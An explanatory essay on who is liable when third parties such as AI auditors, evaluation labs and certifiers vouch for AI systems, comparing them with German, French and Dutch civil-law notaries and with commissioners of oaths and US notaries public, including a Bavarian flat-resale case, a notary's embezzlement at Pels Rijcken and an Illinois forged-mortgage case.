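# Liability for third parties who vouch for AI systems and outputs

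## Who vouches for AI, and who relies on it

Third-party attestation means having an outsider vouch for something that one party offers and another cannot easily check. Accountants do this for company accounts, and notaries for signatures. In AI, the outsider might state that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, that a new model is safe to release, or that a photograph came from a camera and not an image generator. The general word for such an outsider is *attester*, meaning a third party who states to others that a fact, act, system or output is as claimed.

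Until 2026, little law governed AI attesters. In July of that year, Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In September, California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on who may act as an auditor. The question of who pays when an attester is wrong is older and harder, and legislators have so far mostly left it to the courts.

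A developer of software that reads chest scans might hire an auditing firm before launch. The firm runs the software on a few thousand scans and reports that it finds tumours as often as the developer claims. A hospital's managers read the report and buy the software. A year later, the software misses a tumour in a scan from a type of scanner that the auditor never tested.

The developer here is the *client*, which pays for the audit of its system. The auditing firm is the attester, which vouches for that system. The hospital is the *relying party* because it acted on the auditor's statement. It has no contract with the auditor. The patient also relied on the audit, but in a looser way, since she never saw the report and only assumed that hospitals do not buy untested software.

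The auditor has no contract with the customers who rely on its report because the developer commissions the audit before it knows who they will be, then shows them all the same report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, counts this as a benefit, since firms and government agencies can rely on a shared assessment instead of each testing the system alone. If two hundred hospitals each had to engage the auditor, most of the saving would be lost. But sharing one report also means that the auditor collects one fee and could be liable to all two hundred hospitals and their patients.

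Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) describes a pattern in which patients harmed by defective software sue the developer, the hospital or both. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, for instance, a drug-management program's screen led physicians to believe that they had scheduled medication when they had not, and the court upheld the claim that the interface was defective. A patient harmed by an AI system will probably not sue its auditor, but in California the audit may still be evidence in the case. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

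To sue the auditor itself successfully, she would need a rule that gives her a claim without a contract, and countries disagree about that even on identical facts. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. It had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to carry out the assessments for the CE mark, which medical devices need to be sold in the EU. The women who received the implants had no contract with TÜV. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) traces their lawsuits. One plaintiff argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive on medical devices put TÜV under no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine individual implants or inspect the manufacturer's books. It added that the certifier's duties are meant to protect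 patients, but left each country to decide whether patients can claim damages for a breach. Germany's highest civil court cleared TÜV. French courts found it negligent for the same conduct, which made compensation possible for thousands of women.

### Three kinds of statement

How far an attester can fairly answer for a mistake depends on what it stated. The narrowest statement is that an act took place. A commissioner of oaths, who is authorized to take sworn statements, vouches that someone came in and swore the oath, but not that the content is true. The commissioner saw the act, and the act is over. The main risks are impostors and forged passports, and an insurer can look up how often these have occurred and set a premium.

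An attester can go further and state that a fact is true, for example that an implant contains medical silicone or that a model was trained with a certain amount of computing power. Brundage and colleagues call this work *verification*, meaning confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true. There is a right answer, but the client usually holds the evidence and can hide or forge it. An insurer therefore has to price the client's honesty as well as the attester's care, and a mistake may come to light only after years of sales.

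The hardest claim to vouch for is that a system is good enough. That depends on the purpose and the measure, and it is partly a forecast. Accountants work with settled terms such as "going concern", but Langenbucher points out that "fairness" and "explainability" have no comparable agreed meaning, and that benchmarks for them will arrive only after the event, if at all. The Center for Democracy and Technology's explainer *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors intend, and that it is hard to foresee how people will use a system. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding that was accurate on the day of the audit can mislead within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it.

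Insurers dislike forecasting AI liability because they have no long record of claims to work from. Legal standards are also so vague that insurers cannot predict whether a court would find fault, so Langenbucher expects cover to be expensive. In addition, the same misjudgement recurs in every hospital that installed the software. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers already exclude AI-related harms altogether.

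(This ordering is an inference from how each statement comes about, not a measured result, and it will have exceptions. A plain accuracy test may be easier to check than a fact that the client has hidden well.)

Real audits often mix these kinds. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) both to verify a company's claims and to judge its practices against standards. California's legislature narrowed its definition of an audit while drafting SB 813. An earlier version defined a covered audit as one that assesses whether a system meets minimum legal requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted version, as CalMatters reproduces it, refers only to the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that compliance with state law requires. An auditor can get much closer to proving that controls exist than to proving that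 a system is safe, but a hospital manager who sees the word "audited" may not notice the difference. Writers on financial auditing call the difference between what the public thinks an attester checked and what it did check the *expectation gap*. Langenbucher expects this gap to be wider in AI than in accounting.

### The attesters now at work

Bias auditors check whether an automated tool, typically one for hiring, favours some groups over others. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use such tools to obtain an independent audit, but the auditor needs no licence or other credential.

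Frontier AI auditors examine whole companies, not just their products. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, they would see confidential material and grade each audit on a four-step scale of how much confidence it supports. The Illinois mandate for frontier AI audits begins on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary written before the signing.

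Evaluation labs, such as the nonprofit METR, test the models themselves, for example to find out whether a model can help carry out a cyberattack. Two government labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

Notified bodies are organisations, mostly private, that an EU state designates to assess products against EU law. TÜV acted as one in the PIP affair. The EU's AI Act relies on them to assess certain biometric systems and products such as medical devices, which would probably include the hospital's scan reader. Most other developers of high-risk AI may assess their own systems.

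California has added independent verification organisations (IVOs) to the bodies that vouch for AI. Under SB 813, a state agency must decide by January 1, 2028 how auditors with "demonstrated expertise" can earn the title. Developers do not have to hire one. *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that AB 1405 adds a general register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and that from that date only registered auditors may carry out covered audits. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, objected that a state title gives an auditor credibility with customers, courts and the public whether or not the auditor deserves it. OpenAI, one of its members, supported both laws. SB 813 does require the agency to post a notice that its criteria do not amount to an endorsement of any AI system, but a notice on an agency website seems unlikely to do much to offset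 the credibility that comes with the title.

Provenance verifiers vouch for where a picture or recording came from, or whether AI made it. They include the organizations that issue or check the digital certificates that cameras and editing programs use to sign files. A label that an AI company puts on its own images is different because no third party vouches for it.

### What can happen to a bad attester

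The client can sue for breach of contract if the audit was poor, but often it does not want to. If the auditor was too generous, the client got the result it wanted and someone else bore the loss.

That person would usually sue in *negligence*. She must show that the attester owed her a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards people in her position), that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her loss. The patient's lawyer would first have to argue that an auditor hired by the developer owed a duty to a patient it had never dealt with, and then establish what a careful auditor would have tested. Under *strict liability*, the attester is liable for harm done by a system it passed, even if it was careful. EU law applies a version of strict liability to manufacturers, which now include software makers, but it doesn't cover certifiers because they are not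 manufacturers.

Other sanctions punish without compensating. A professional body can reprimand or suspend a member, and a state can take away the member's licence. SB 813 lists grounds that the agency must consider before it removes an IVO's designation, including misrepresentations in audit reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Losing the designation may hurt a firm that depends on audits for its income more than a damages award would, but the patient gets nothing from it. Latham & Watkins note that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that McDermott summarised gave private persons no right to sue.

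Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that attesters can pay what they owe. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance. Langenbucher finds it unclear whether the policy must cover claims by third parties, and thinks it more likely that it protects the developer. Either way, liability insurance pays only what the attester legally owes, so a patient with no legal claim against the attester gets nothing from the policy.

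The remaining check on auditors is reputation. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from a group that campaigns for AI audits, cites Arthur Andersen as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. The accounting firm approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed as a result. Langenbucher is less confident in reputation, because it works only when outsiders can see that the auditor failed. A start-up also has no reputation to lose yet, so it may be rational for it to grow by pleasing clients. The Andersen case supports these doubts too, since the firm had a strong reputation to protect and still approved Enron's books.

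### Shaded answers and careless answers

A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to slant a report, while negligence is a lack of care in preparing it. Either can occur without the other, but people tend to confuse them because both can lead to a bad report.

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR investigated the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using credits that OpenAI paid for. The investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for the use of a model. The Transparency Coalition calls the incident the "OpenAI attack on Hugging Face", so OpenAI was paying for part of an investigation into itself. That is a possible conflict of interest even if METR's findings were entirely accurate. Conversely, an auditor with no stake in the result may still do incomplete work, for example by forgetting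 to test half of a set of scanners.

Lawsuits are a poor remedy for auditors' conflicts of interest. A claimant has to prove that the auditor fell below some standard, and when the auditor has said that a system was good enough, a biased judgement can pass for an honest difference of opinion. Rules that apply before the audit starts look more promising. SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses but forbids any payment that depends on the result. New York's bias auditors may hold no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and they call for an urgent search for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

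An auditor can satisfy all of these rules and still be incompetent. Preventing careless audits requires qualifications, agreed methods and the prospect of paying damages. The Business Software Alliance fairly complained that SB 813, at least in the late-August version it was commenting on, did not require applicants to have minimum experience, recognised accreditation or outside validation of their methods.

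### Where the positions part

Proposals for governing AI attesters fall roughly into four camps. The first would let people sue a careless attester they relied on, as the French courts allowed in the PIP case. The second, which includes Langenbucher, who argues against strict liability, would instead accredit and supervise attesters in advance. The third wants governments to license private verifiers who compete for developers' business, and to give some legal protection to the developers they certify. The fourth would give much of the checking to insurers, who lose their own money when they misjudge a risk.

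These camps disagree about whether a client should choose and pay its own attester, what a careful AI audit consists of while the methods are still changing, and how much liability an attester can bear before nobody will take the job. They also disagree about whether the signer of a file, the issuer of the certificate or the body that checked it should be liable to a person fooled by a false mark of origin. Two much older occupations have faced versions of these problems. Commissioners of oaths are lightly licensed and vouch for very little. Civil-law notaries are lawyers in public office who vouch for a great deal and are personally liable for their errors.

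## Civil-law notaries: a public office with personal liability

Civil-law notaries, found in most of continental Europe, draw up and authenticate legal documents such as property sales, wills and company charters. They have little in common with the American notary public. A translator's note in KNB's *Notaries Act*, an English version of the Dutch statute from the Dutch notaries' professional body, warns against confusing the two.

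A notary who seals a deed certifies that the right people appeared, that they were told its legal effects, and that the transaction is legally valid. If the notary was careless about any of this, the people harmed can claim damages even if they had no contract with the notary.

### One flat, sold twice

In September 2006, a notary recorded a property dealer's purchase of a two-room flat in Germany, with a parking space, for €65,000. Thirteen days later, a private buyer signed an offer before the same notary to buy the flat from the dealer for €120,000, although the land register did not yet show the dealer as its owner. The dealer accepted in October. The facts come from *Dienstpflichtverletzungen eines Notars bei der Beurkundung von Kaufverträgen* (2025), a disciplinary judgment against the notary by Bavaria's supreme court (BayObLG).

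In an ordinary sale of a flat, the notary first looks up who owns it and what mortgages burden it, then drafts the contract. Some countries make a consumer wait two weeks between receiving the draft and signing, according to Bender (2024), in *Judge Without Lawsuit*, a short guide to the profession produced with support from Germany's Federal Chamber of Notaries. At the meeting, the notary must find out what the two sides want, clear up the facts, explain the legal consequences and put their declarations into unambiguous words, according to FIM-Portal's *Notarisation by a notary public*, a German government guide. The notary works for neither side and must tell the buyer if a clause is bad for them, even if the seller booked the appointment.

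The notary's work continues after the contract is signed. According to the German Federal Government's *Draft Law on the Digitisation of the Execution of Real Estate Contracts*, Germans sign more than a million real estate contracts a year, and in many cases the land registry will not register the buyer as owner until various authorities have issued certificates. The notary collects the paperwork, reports the sale to the tax office, and arranges the steps so that the buyer does not pay before the title is safe.

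The finished deed has far more legal force than an audit report. Courts treat it as full proof of what the parties declared. It can also let a lender foreclose without suing first, which is why Bender calls notarial acts "anticipated judgments".

A deed does not vouch for the price, though. Section 14 of the German notaries' statute, available in English as LawEuro's *Federal Code for Notaries (Bundesnotarordnung)* in its version of October 2017, obliges a notary to refuse to act when the parties recognisably pursue unlawful or dishonest ends. A steep mark-up alone doesn't usually meet that test. The Bavarian court, BayObLG, looked for further signs, and named a short gap between purchase and resale and obviously inexperienced buyers. The price of the flat in this case had risen by 85% in under two weeks. Between 2006 and 2008, the notary's office had handled ten such resales for the dealer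 or his company, and the court held that the notary had deliberately breached his duty to refuse in eight of them.

### Getting the post and keeping it

Under the Code, each German state's justice ministry appoints only as many notaries as the administration of justice needs and assigns each one to a particular place. Every candidate must be qualified to serve as a judge. In some parts of the country, notaries do no other work, and candidates normally spend three years as trainees first, on roughly the pay of a judge on probation. In other parts, practising lawyers hold the office alongside their practice. They need five years' experience and must pass a separate exam with four five-hour papers, which two examiners mark without knowing who wrote them.

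Notaries must charge the fee that the law prescribes. They may waive or reduce it only out of moral duty or common decency, and only if their chamber (the regional professional body, which every notary belongs to) agrees. They may not share a fee with anyone, so they cannot pay an estate agent for referrals. They also have a duty to serve, and anyone they turn away without sufficient reason can complain to the regional court. Without this duty, notaries could avoid the poorly paid small transactions and still collect the fixed fee on the large ones.

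To prevent conflicts of interest, notaries may not arrange loans or property deals, stand surety for a party, or hold shares in certain property businesses. A separate law, the Notarial Recording Act, bars them from acting in matters in which they or their close relatives have a stake, and a notary who repeatedly and grossly breaks that rule loses the office. Notaries also may not advertise in ways that conflict with the office.

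Judges do most of the supervising. The president of the regional court audits each notary regularly, starting within two years of appointment, and may carry out random checks without giving a reason. The auditors read a large number of deeds, recalculate fees, and check the money and valuables that the notary holds for others. Sanctions range from a reprimand, through fines of up to €50,000 (more if the motive was greed), to dismissal. One of the three judges in the disciplinary court is a notary.

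France has a similar system, in which the justice minister appoints notaries and the state sets their fees. Bender treats limited numbers of notaries, assigned districts and fees tied to the value of the transaction as core elements of civil-law notary systems generally.

On paper, these rules are about as strict as professional regulation gets, but the Bavarian case was slow. It began in August 2012 with a complaint to the notaries' chamber rather than a routine audit, about four years after the last of the ten resales. The judgment came in April 2025. Prosecutors wanted the notary removed from office. The court instead removed him from his seat, which under the Code requires the ministry to assign him another. The court intended this as a warning that he would permanently lose his office if he committed further offences.

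### Who pays for a bad deed

Section 19 of the Code makes the notary liable for the loss. The victim has to show that the notary intentionally or negligently breached an official duty owed to that victim, and that the breach caused the loss. The duty comes from the office, so it does not matter who ordered or paid for the deed.

A negligent notary is liable only if the victim cannot recover from anyone else. This protection does not apply when a client sues over money left for safekeeping or over free-standing legal advice, or when the notary's wrongdoing was intentional. In all these cases, the state does not pay in the notary's place, even though notaries exercise state authority and the state appoints them, fixes their income and inspects their files.

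The man who bought the flat had to go through these steps when his rental income failed and he could not keep up the loan payments. He sued the dealer, and in February 2012 a court found the sale usurious and ordered the dealer to refund the €120,000 in exchange for the flat. By then the dealer had filed for insolvency and the judgment was worthless. The buyer turned to the notary, who settled for €16,000 in August 2014, almost eight years after the signing. The settlement was less than a third of the mark-up. Another buyer, who had paid €124,000 for a flat that cost the dealer half as much, also won an uncollectable judgment and got €18,214 from the notary.

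Notaries must take out insurance before they can take office, and they lose the office if they let the cover lapse. Section 19a sets the minimum at €500,000 for each insured event, and insurers may cap a year's payments at twice that. Deutsche Rück's *Berufshaftpflicht für Kammerberufe*, a reinsurer's guide, still gave the same minimum in 2022. Victims can ask the ministry or the chamber who the insurer is.

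Insurers may exclude intentional breaches from ordinary liability insurance, even though the victims of a notary who steals or knowingly helps a swindler need the money most. German law therefore requires the chambers to buy a second policy for all their members. This policy must provide at least €250,000 per event for deliberate wrongdoing, and a further €500,000 for other losses that exceed the notary's own cover. BCA's *Infoblatt Kammerberufe* (2024), a broker's fact sheet, still lists the €500,000 layers side by side. The chambers may also run a fund that pays victims of deliberate wrongdoing, though they have no legal obligation to do so.

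With two layers of cover, a victim could easily be stuck between one insurer arguing that the notary acted deliberately and another arguing that the notary was only careless. To prevent this, the Code requires the notary's own insurer to pay first if the only dispute is whether the breach was intentional. The insurer must pay up to the minimum sum that the policy for deliberate wrongdoing would cover, and recover the money afterwards. In a case before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, reproduced in Omnilex (2011), the liability insurer had paid a victim €89,945, although a court had already found that the notary had knowingly broken his duty. The chambers' fund then refused to reimburse the insurer because the victim had reported the loss too late. The victim had been compensated in 2008 and was not involved in this dispute. The same court later held, in a judgment in Omnilex (2014), that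 a victim need not ask the second insurer before claiming from the first.

France pools the risk further than Germany does. *Responsibilities and obligations of a notary*, a 2017 page on the French profession's site, notaires.fr, describes successive layers of cover. Compulsory insurance covers harm from mistakes and negligence by notaries or their staff. Regional guarantee funds, and then a central one, cover what conventional insurance cannot, including wilful misconduct. Notaries' contributions finance all these funds, and if the funds are exhausted, all the notaries in France pay collectively. A French notary therefore partly guarantees every other French notary's honesty, whereas German notaries share the risk of colleagues' misconduct mostly by paying for a group policy with a ceiling.

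Austria and Hungary require less minimum cover than Germany. Austria requires €400,000 per event, according to *Professional liability insurance (notaries)* on USP, an official business portal, but a notary who holds larger sums in trust must buy extra cover of up to €10 million. A notary who fails to maintain the policy faces suspension, according to JUSLINE, which publishes the Austrian statute. Hungary requires 50 million forints. *The liability of civil law notaries*, on kozjegyzo.hu, converts this to €164,000 and describes it as the highest among the country's legal professions. Victims in Hungary must also exhaust ordinary remedies before they can sue. Austria's extra cover seems the most sensible feature of the three systems because it ties the cover to the amount that could go missing.

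### Do fixed fees and closed entry earn their keep?

The profession argues that its privileges make its neutrality possible. Buyers and sellers have reason to distrust each other's lawyers, so without a notary they would each hire their own. Bender argues that because a notary's mandate comes from the state and not from either party, both can trust the same person and pay only once. The law fixes the fee, so a client can't haggle over it or threaten to take the work to someone cheaper. The number of posts is limited, so notaries earn enough to refuse a client. Fees rise with the value of the transaction, so expensive sales subsidise cheap ones, some of which cost the notary more than they bring in.

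Bender also points out that German notaries filed over 78 times as many money-laundering reports in 2022 as German lawyers, who greatly outnumber them. But notaries see nearly every property sale and lawyers do not, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from vigilance. The argument about fees also has a weakness, because clients still choose their notary. A fixed fee stops them from bargaining over price, but notaries can still gain from repeat business. The Bavarian dealer was a repeat customer. For eight of the ten flats, both the purchase and the resale went through the same notary's office.

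Critics see the profession as an ordinary cartel. The public has to use a notary, cannot negotiate the fee, and cannot opt out of paying for the cross-subsidy. Young lawyers who could do the work have to wait for a post. Exceptions to the fixed fees also tend to shrink. A 2021 bill in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, proposed tighter limits on fee waivers and included an estimate that notaries would gain about €2.1 million a year as a result. The European Commission has complained about weak competition in the profession, but *Liberalisation of the Dutch notary profession* (Kuijpers, Noailly and Vollaard, 2005) observes that reforming protected professions is politically very difficult in many countries.

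The Dutch Notary Act of 1999 abolished the cap on the number of notaries and phased out fixed fees, leaving notaries entirely free to set their own prices from the second half of 2003. The training requirements and the notaries' monopoly remained. An official review by the Commissie Evaluatie Wet op het notarisambt confirms that the legislature wanted more competition among notaries.

The effect of the 1999 reform is surprisingly hard to determine. In *Competition and Quality in the Notary Profession*, Nahuis and Noailly (2005) measured competition by whether the profit gap between efficient and inefficient offices widened, as it should when competition is strong, and by how much a new office in a town reduced the profit margins of existing ones. Competition rose after 1999, but only by about as much as it had fallen since 1996. In local markets, where families buy houses and make wills,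 it returned to its starting level. Few new notaries had opened their own offices. Junior notaries preferred to join existing offices, partly because a new office needed an approved business plan and had to offer every kind of notarial service.

Clients cannot tell whether a deed is legally sound, so Nahuis and Noailly measured quality by counting how often the Land Registry recorded corrections to notaries' deeds. In 1995, notaries with competitors in town had their deeds corrected less often than those without, but by 2003 they had them corrected more often. Clients did not notice friendlier or faster service to make up for this. If anything, clients surveyed in 2002 were less satisfied where there was more competition.

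It is unclear whether price competition made notaries sloppy, though the profession's defenders conclude that it did. A year after its earlier study, CPB accepted in *Visie marktwerking notariaat* (2006) that hidden quality had slipped somewhat, but noted that competition had not actually increased. The data also stop in January 2003, before prices were entirely free. A later paper by the same pair, Noailly and Nahuis's *Entry and competition in the Dutch notary profession* (2010), found that a new office does affect how notaries in a town behave, which suggests that competition can work where new offices open.

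Evidence on prices is thinner and comes mostly from people with a financial interest. In 2009, two-thirds of the country's 800 notary firms asked their professional body for help, particularly minimum fees on property transactions. DutchNews' *Notaries call for minimum fees* (2009) reports their claim that average turnover had fallen by 25% that year and profits by 70%. They blamed a price war as well as the recession. House sales were also collapsing in 2009, so those figures don't isolate the effect of free pricing, but the firms would hardly have asked for minimum fees if prices had held steady. Van den Bergh and Montangie, two law professors, conclude from the Dutch experience that fee regulation remains necessary to keep notarial services accessible. Their article draws partly on a study that the French, Dutch and Belgian notaries' federations commissioned, though they present the views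 as their own.

The Dutch reform doesn't prove either side right. Freeing fees seems risky when customers cannot see what they are buying, but the size of the risk is unknown. Nahuis and Noailly argue that reputation and liability do not work well enough in this market to keep quality up, so minimum standards have to stay even when fees are deregulated. This theoretical point may be more useful than their estimates.

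### The fraud at Pels Rijcken

Fees and entry rules are meant to remove the temptation to please a client, but they do little to stop a notary from stealing. Frank Oranje was a notary and the chairman of Pels Rijcken, the firm that acts as the Dutch state's lawyer. He embezzled about €11 million from the account in which the firm held other people's money, and had been doing so since at least 2003, according to *Onderzoek fraude door mr. F.J. Oranje bij advocaten -en notarissenkantoor Pels Rijcken*, a summary by Bureau Financieel Toezicht, the supervisor of Dutch notaries. He moved money through several foundations, forged documents, submitted false internal invoices and kept interest that belonged to clients. Advocatie reports that some of the files belonged to the government.

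Fiscal investigators caught Oranje before the profession or its supervisor did. They had been investigating since September 2019, according to Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site. A letter from Pels Rijcken to the government says the firm learned of the investigation a year later, when prosecutors wrote to it about three closed files. The firm told the supervisor in October 2020, and Oranje died the following month.

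The supervisor concluded that Oranje had acted alone and that no other notary had profited, but that the firm had ignored its own office rules and his colleagues had failed to monitor the client account balance. A disciplinary court reprimanded two notaries and a candidate notary. It considered a suspension justified but chose the lighter penalty, partly because both notaries were leaving the profession. It rejected their defence that the scheme had been sophisticated, calling Oranje's methods "more brazen than brilliant", Advocatie reports. The head of the local bar separately cleared the firm's lawyers of involvement but put the firm under closer supervision for nine months, according to Advocatie's *Haagse deken geen betrokkenheid Pels Rijcken advocaten bij fraude notaris Oranje*. The firm had presented itself as a victim, but *Fraude bij Pels Rijcken*, a Dutch law-journal article, argues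 that it had made the fraud possible and shares responsibility.

As for compensation, Oranje's heirs sold his villa in The Hague for €3.4 million and set the money aside towards repayment, according to Advocatie.

This could last so long largely because Dutch notaries calculate for themselves how much client money they should be holding. Bureau Financieel Toezicht points out that colleagues, the outside accountant and the supervisor all depend on that calculation. All three were therefore checking the account against a figure that came from the thief. The supervisor now wants a uniform calculation method. It also plans to ask banks to share signs of fraud in notaries' accounts, which would give it at least one source that the notary does not control.

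### What AI auditors could take from this

Applying notarial rules to AI auditors is a matter of inference, and some of them travel badly.

Of the rules governing notaries, the direct duty would be the easiest to apply to AI auditors. A legislature could provide that an auditor owes care to the people its report affects, whoever commissioned it, so that claimants would not have to argue about contracts. It would still have to define how far the duty extends. A notary meets most of the people who could lose money on a deed, and the price of the property roughly limits the damage, whereas an auditor of software that reads medical scans meets neither the hospital managers nor the patients.

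Under Germany's rule that victims of negligence must try everyone else first, the patient would claim from the developer and the hospital, and the auditor would pay only if neither could. That would make auditing much easier to insure, but the auditor of a rich developer would almost never pay for carelessness, because the developer always could. The rule would mainly expose auditors of start-ups that later go bankrupt to liability, which seems backwards if the largest developers build the most dangerous systems. It would also be slow, as it was for the buyer of the flat.

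Compulsory insurance needs suitable terms as well as a higher minimum sum. Section 19a allows insurers to treat all breaches in one piece of official business as a single insured event. That is reasonable for a deed, but if two hundred hospitals relied on one careless audit, a similar clause would leave them €500,000 to share, or €2,500 each. Austria's approach, in which the required cover grows with the sums at stake, would be a better model for audits with hundreds of readers. The German rule that the first insurer pays and argues later would be easy to copy, and it might be the most valuable rule for a patient, since proving whether an auditor was careless or corrupt could take years.

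Fixed fees are a poor fit for AI audits. They work for notaries because one flat sale is much like another and the law can base the fee on the price. An audit of a hiring tool might take a few weeks, while an audit of a frontier developer could occupy a team for most of a year, and no obvious figure tracks the difference. A fee based on the developer's revenue would overpay for simple checks on large companies and underpay for hard ones on small companies, and a badly underpaid auditor has a strong incentive to cut the testing short. The ban on discounts and referral payments might still be useful, alongside California's existing ban on fees that depend on the result. Even a perfect fee table would not solve the problem of the Bavarian dealer, because a handful of frontier developers would be repeat customers on a far larger scale than any property dealer. There is separate experimental evidence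 on whether someone other than the client should choose the auditor. Capping the number of auditors makes no sense while there are so few of them.

The shared guarantee is the most interesting feature to borrow. If every licensed AI auditor had to help pay for the others' deliberate wrongdoing, honest auditors would have a reason to report firms that sell favourable audits and to insist on strict entry rules. They are also better placed than a state agency to recognise a bad audit. Dutch notaries already review one another's practices. KNB's *Policy effects of peer reviews in the notarial profession* describes these reviews as compulsory and reports that a fellow notary recognises situations more readily than an outsider would.

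Pels Rijcken is a strong reason not to expect too much from members of a shared fund monitoring each other. Oranje's partners worked in the same building as him and risked their own firm's money and name, which is far more than a contribution to a fund, yet they missed his fraud for at least seventeen years. Members with a reason to check on each other can do little without access to records that the suspect did not prepare, and in a large pool each may leave the checking to the rest. AI auditing also has the opposite problem. With only a few firms, each would watch the others closely, but a single large claim could empty the fund and ruin the honest members along with the guilty one. A cap on contributions, as in the German group policy, would make membership bearable but leave some victims without full compensation.

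Inspection is easier to carry over to AI auditors. A regulator could have the right to open any auditor's files without giving a reason, and could repeat a sample of the tests instead of reading the auditor's summary. The regulator would need these repeat tests more than a notarial inspector does, because there is no outside record of auditors' mistakes. Nahuis and Noailly could measure the hidden quality of Dutch notaries only because the Land Registry handled the deeds afterwards and recorded the corrections. AI audits go to the developer and its customers, with no registry to record errors.

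## Commissioners of oaths and notaries public: a narrow statement with light licensing

In English-speaking countries, someone who needs to give a court written evidence usually takes the document to a person who has far less training than a civil-law notary and is responsible for far less. In England and South Africa this person is a commissioner of oaths. In the United States it is a notary public, who also witnesses signatures on deeds and mortgages. The commissioner checks the signer's identity, hears them swear that the document is true, watches them sign, and adds a certificate with the place and date.

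The person who swears, called the deponent, answers for the content. Under section 9 of South Africa's *Justices of the Peace and Commissioners of Oaths Act, 1963*, anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in an affidavit (a written statement under oath) faces the penalties for perjury. A sworn document therefore contains statements by two people, and each answers only for their own. The commissioner doesn't need to understand the document. The South African justice department's *Draft Regulations Governing the Administering of an Oath or Affirmation* (2026) would forbid commissioners from reading it unless they think it necessary.

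### Three light regimes

England's *Commissioners For Oaths Act 1889*, as in force in 1991, requires the commissioner to state truly where and when the deponent took the oath. Commissioners may not act in a case where they represent a party or have an interest. Later statutes, starting with the Solicitors Act 1974, extended the scheme to whole professions, so a practising solicitor can administer oaths without a separate licence.

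In South Africa, the minister can appoint commissioners individually, and they serve at the minister's pleasure. The minister can also designate everyone who holds a certain office, according to Namibia's annotated copy of the *Justices of the Peace and Commissioners of Oaths Act 16 of 1963*. The *Regulations Governing the Administering of an Oath or Affirmation* (1972) fit on two pages. The commissioner asks whether the deponent understands the declaration, whether they object to taking the oath, and whether they consider the oath binding on their conscience. The deponent then signs in the commissioner's presence, and the commissioner may not charge a fee. The regulations give no instructions on checking the deponent's identity.

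The rules bar commissioners from acting in any matter in which they have an interest, but the exemptions are wide. Commissioners who are not attorneys may act if their only interest comes from their job, so a bank clerk could apparently take an affidavit that the bank will use against a customer. Attorneys are exempt for certain official documents. In *Breda NO v The Master of the High Court, Kimberley* (2015), the Supreme Court of Appeal allowed an attorney with an interest in an insolvency to commission the affidavit behind a creditor's claim. These exemptions would be alarming if the commissioner were vouching for the claim, but they are easier to defend when the commissioner states only that someone swore to it, which leaves little room for bias.

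American notaries hold a commission from their state, and their training is short. *The good (civil law?) notary* (Rivero Silva, 2026), a Spanish lawyer's comparison of American and civil-law notaries, reports that New York sets a 40-question multiple-choice exam, which candidates often finish in under an hour, and that Florida requires a three-hour online course. Candidates for the Spanish notariat study full-time for four and a half years on average.

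Many states also require a bond, which is a promise by a surety company to pay people whom the notary harms, up to a fixed sum. The bond protects the public and not the notary, since the surety can demand its money back from the notary afterwards. As of 2025, the required sum was $15,000 in California and $7,500 in Florida. The National Notary Association's *Refinance Fraud* (2026) describes an impostor in North Carolina who tried to borrow about $450,000 against another man's paid-off house. California's bond would have covered a thirtieth of that, and Florida's a sixtieth. (The impostor failed because an attorney and his paralegal, a notary, visited the real owner at home.)

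Notaries who want protection for themselves buy errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers their legal costs as well as settlements.

### A forged signature at a copy shop

Richard Vancura, an investor in Illinois, held a note secured by a mortgage on a house. By December 1995 the note was worth $117,333. Someone forged his signature on a document that transferred the mortgage to another man. The document bore the seal of Gustavo Albear, a notary who worked at a Kinko's copy shop that Vancura had never visited.

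Under the Illinois statute, a notary must determine from personal knowledge or satisfactory evidence that the person present is the one whose signature is on the document. A notary who does this negligently is liable for all the damage to "the persons involved". The surety on the notary's bond is also liable, but only up to the bond's limit. As with the German notary, the victim does not need a contract. Vancura still had to prove what had happened at the counter, at a trial ten years later. Albear didn't remember the document. He thought the seal was his but was "pretty certain" that the signature was not, because it included his middle name, which he never used. He had kept a log in a spiral notebook, which Illinois did not require at the time, but nobody could find it.

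Albear settled before the trial, which left Kinko's as the defendant most able to pay. Vancura had ample grounds to criticize the company's training. The trainer had never been a notary, and Albear described the course as "more marketing than anything else". When a lawyer asked how he could identify someone from a signed document with no photograph, he said that was not his job. The trial court and the appeals court both held Kinko's liable.

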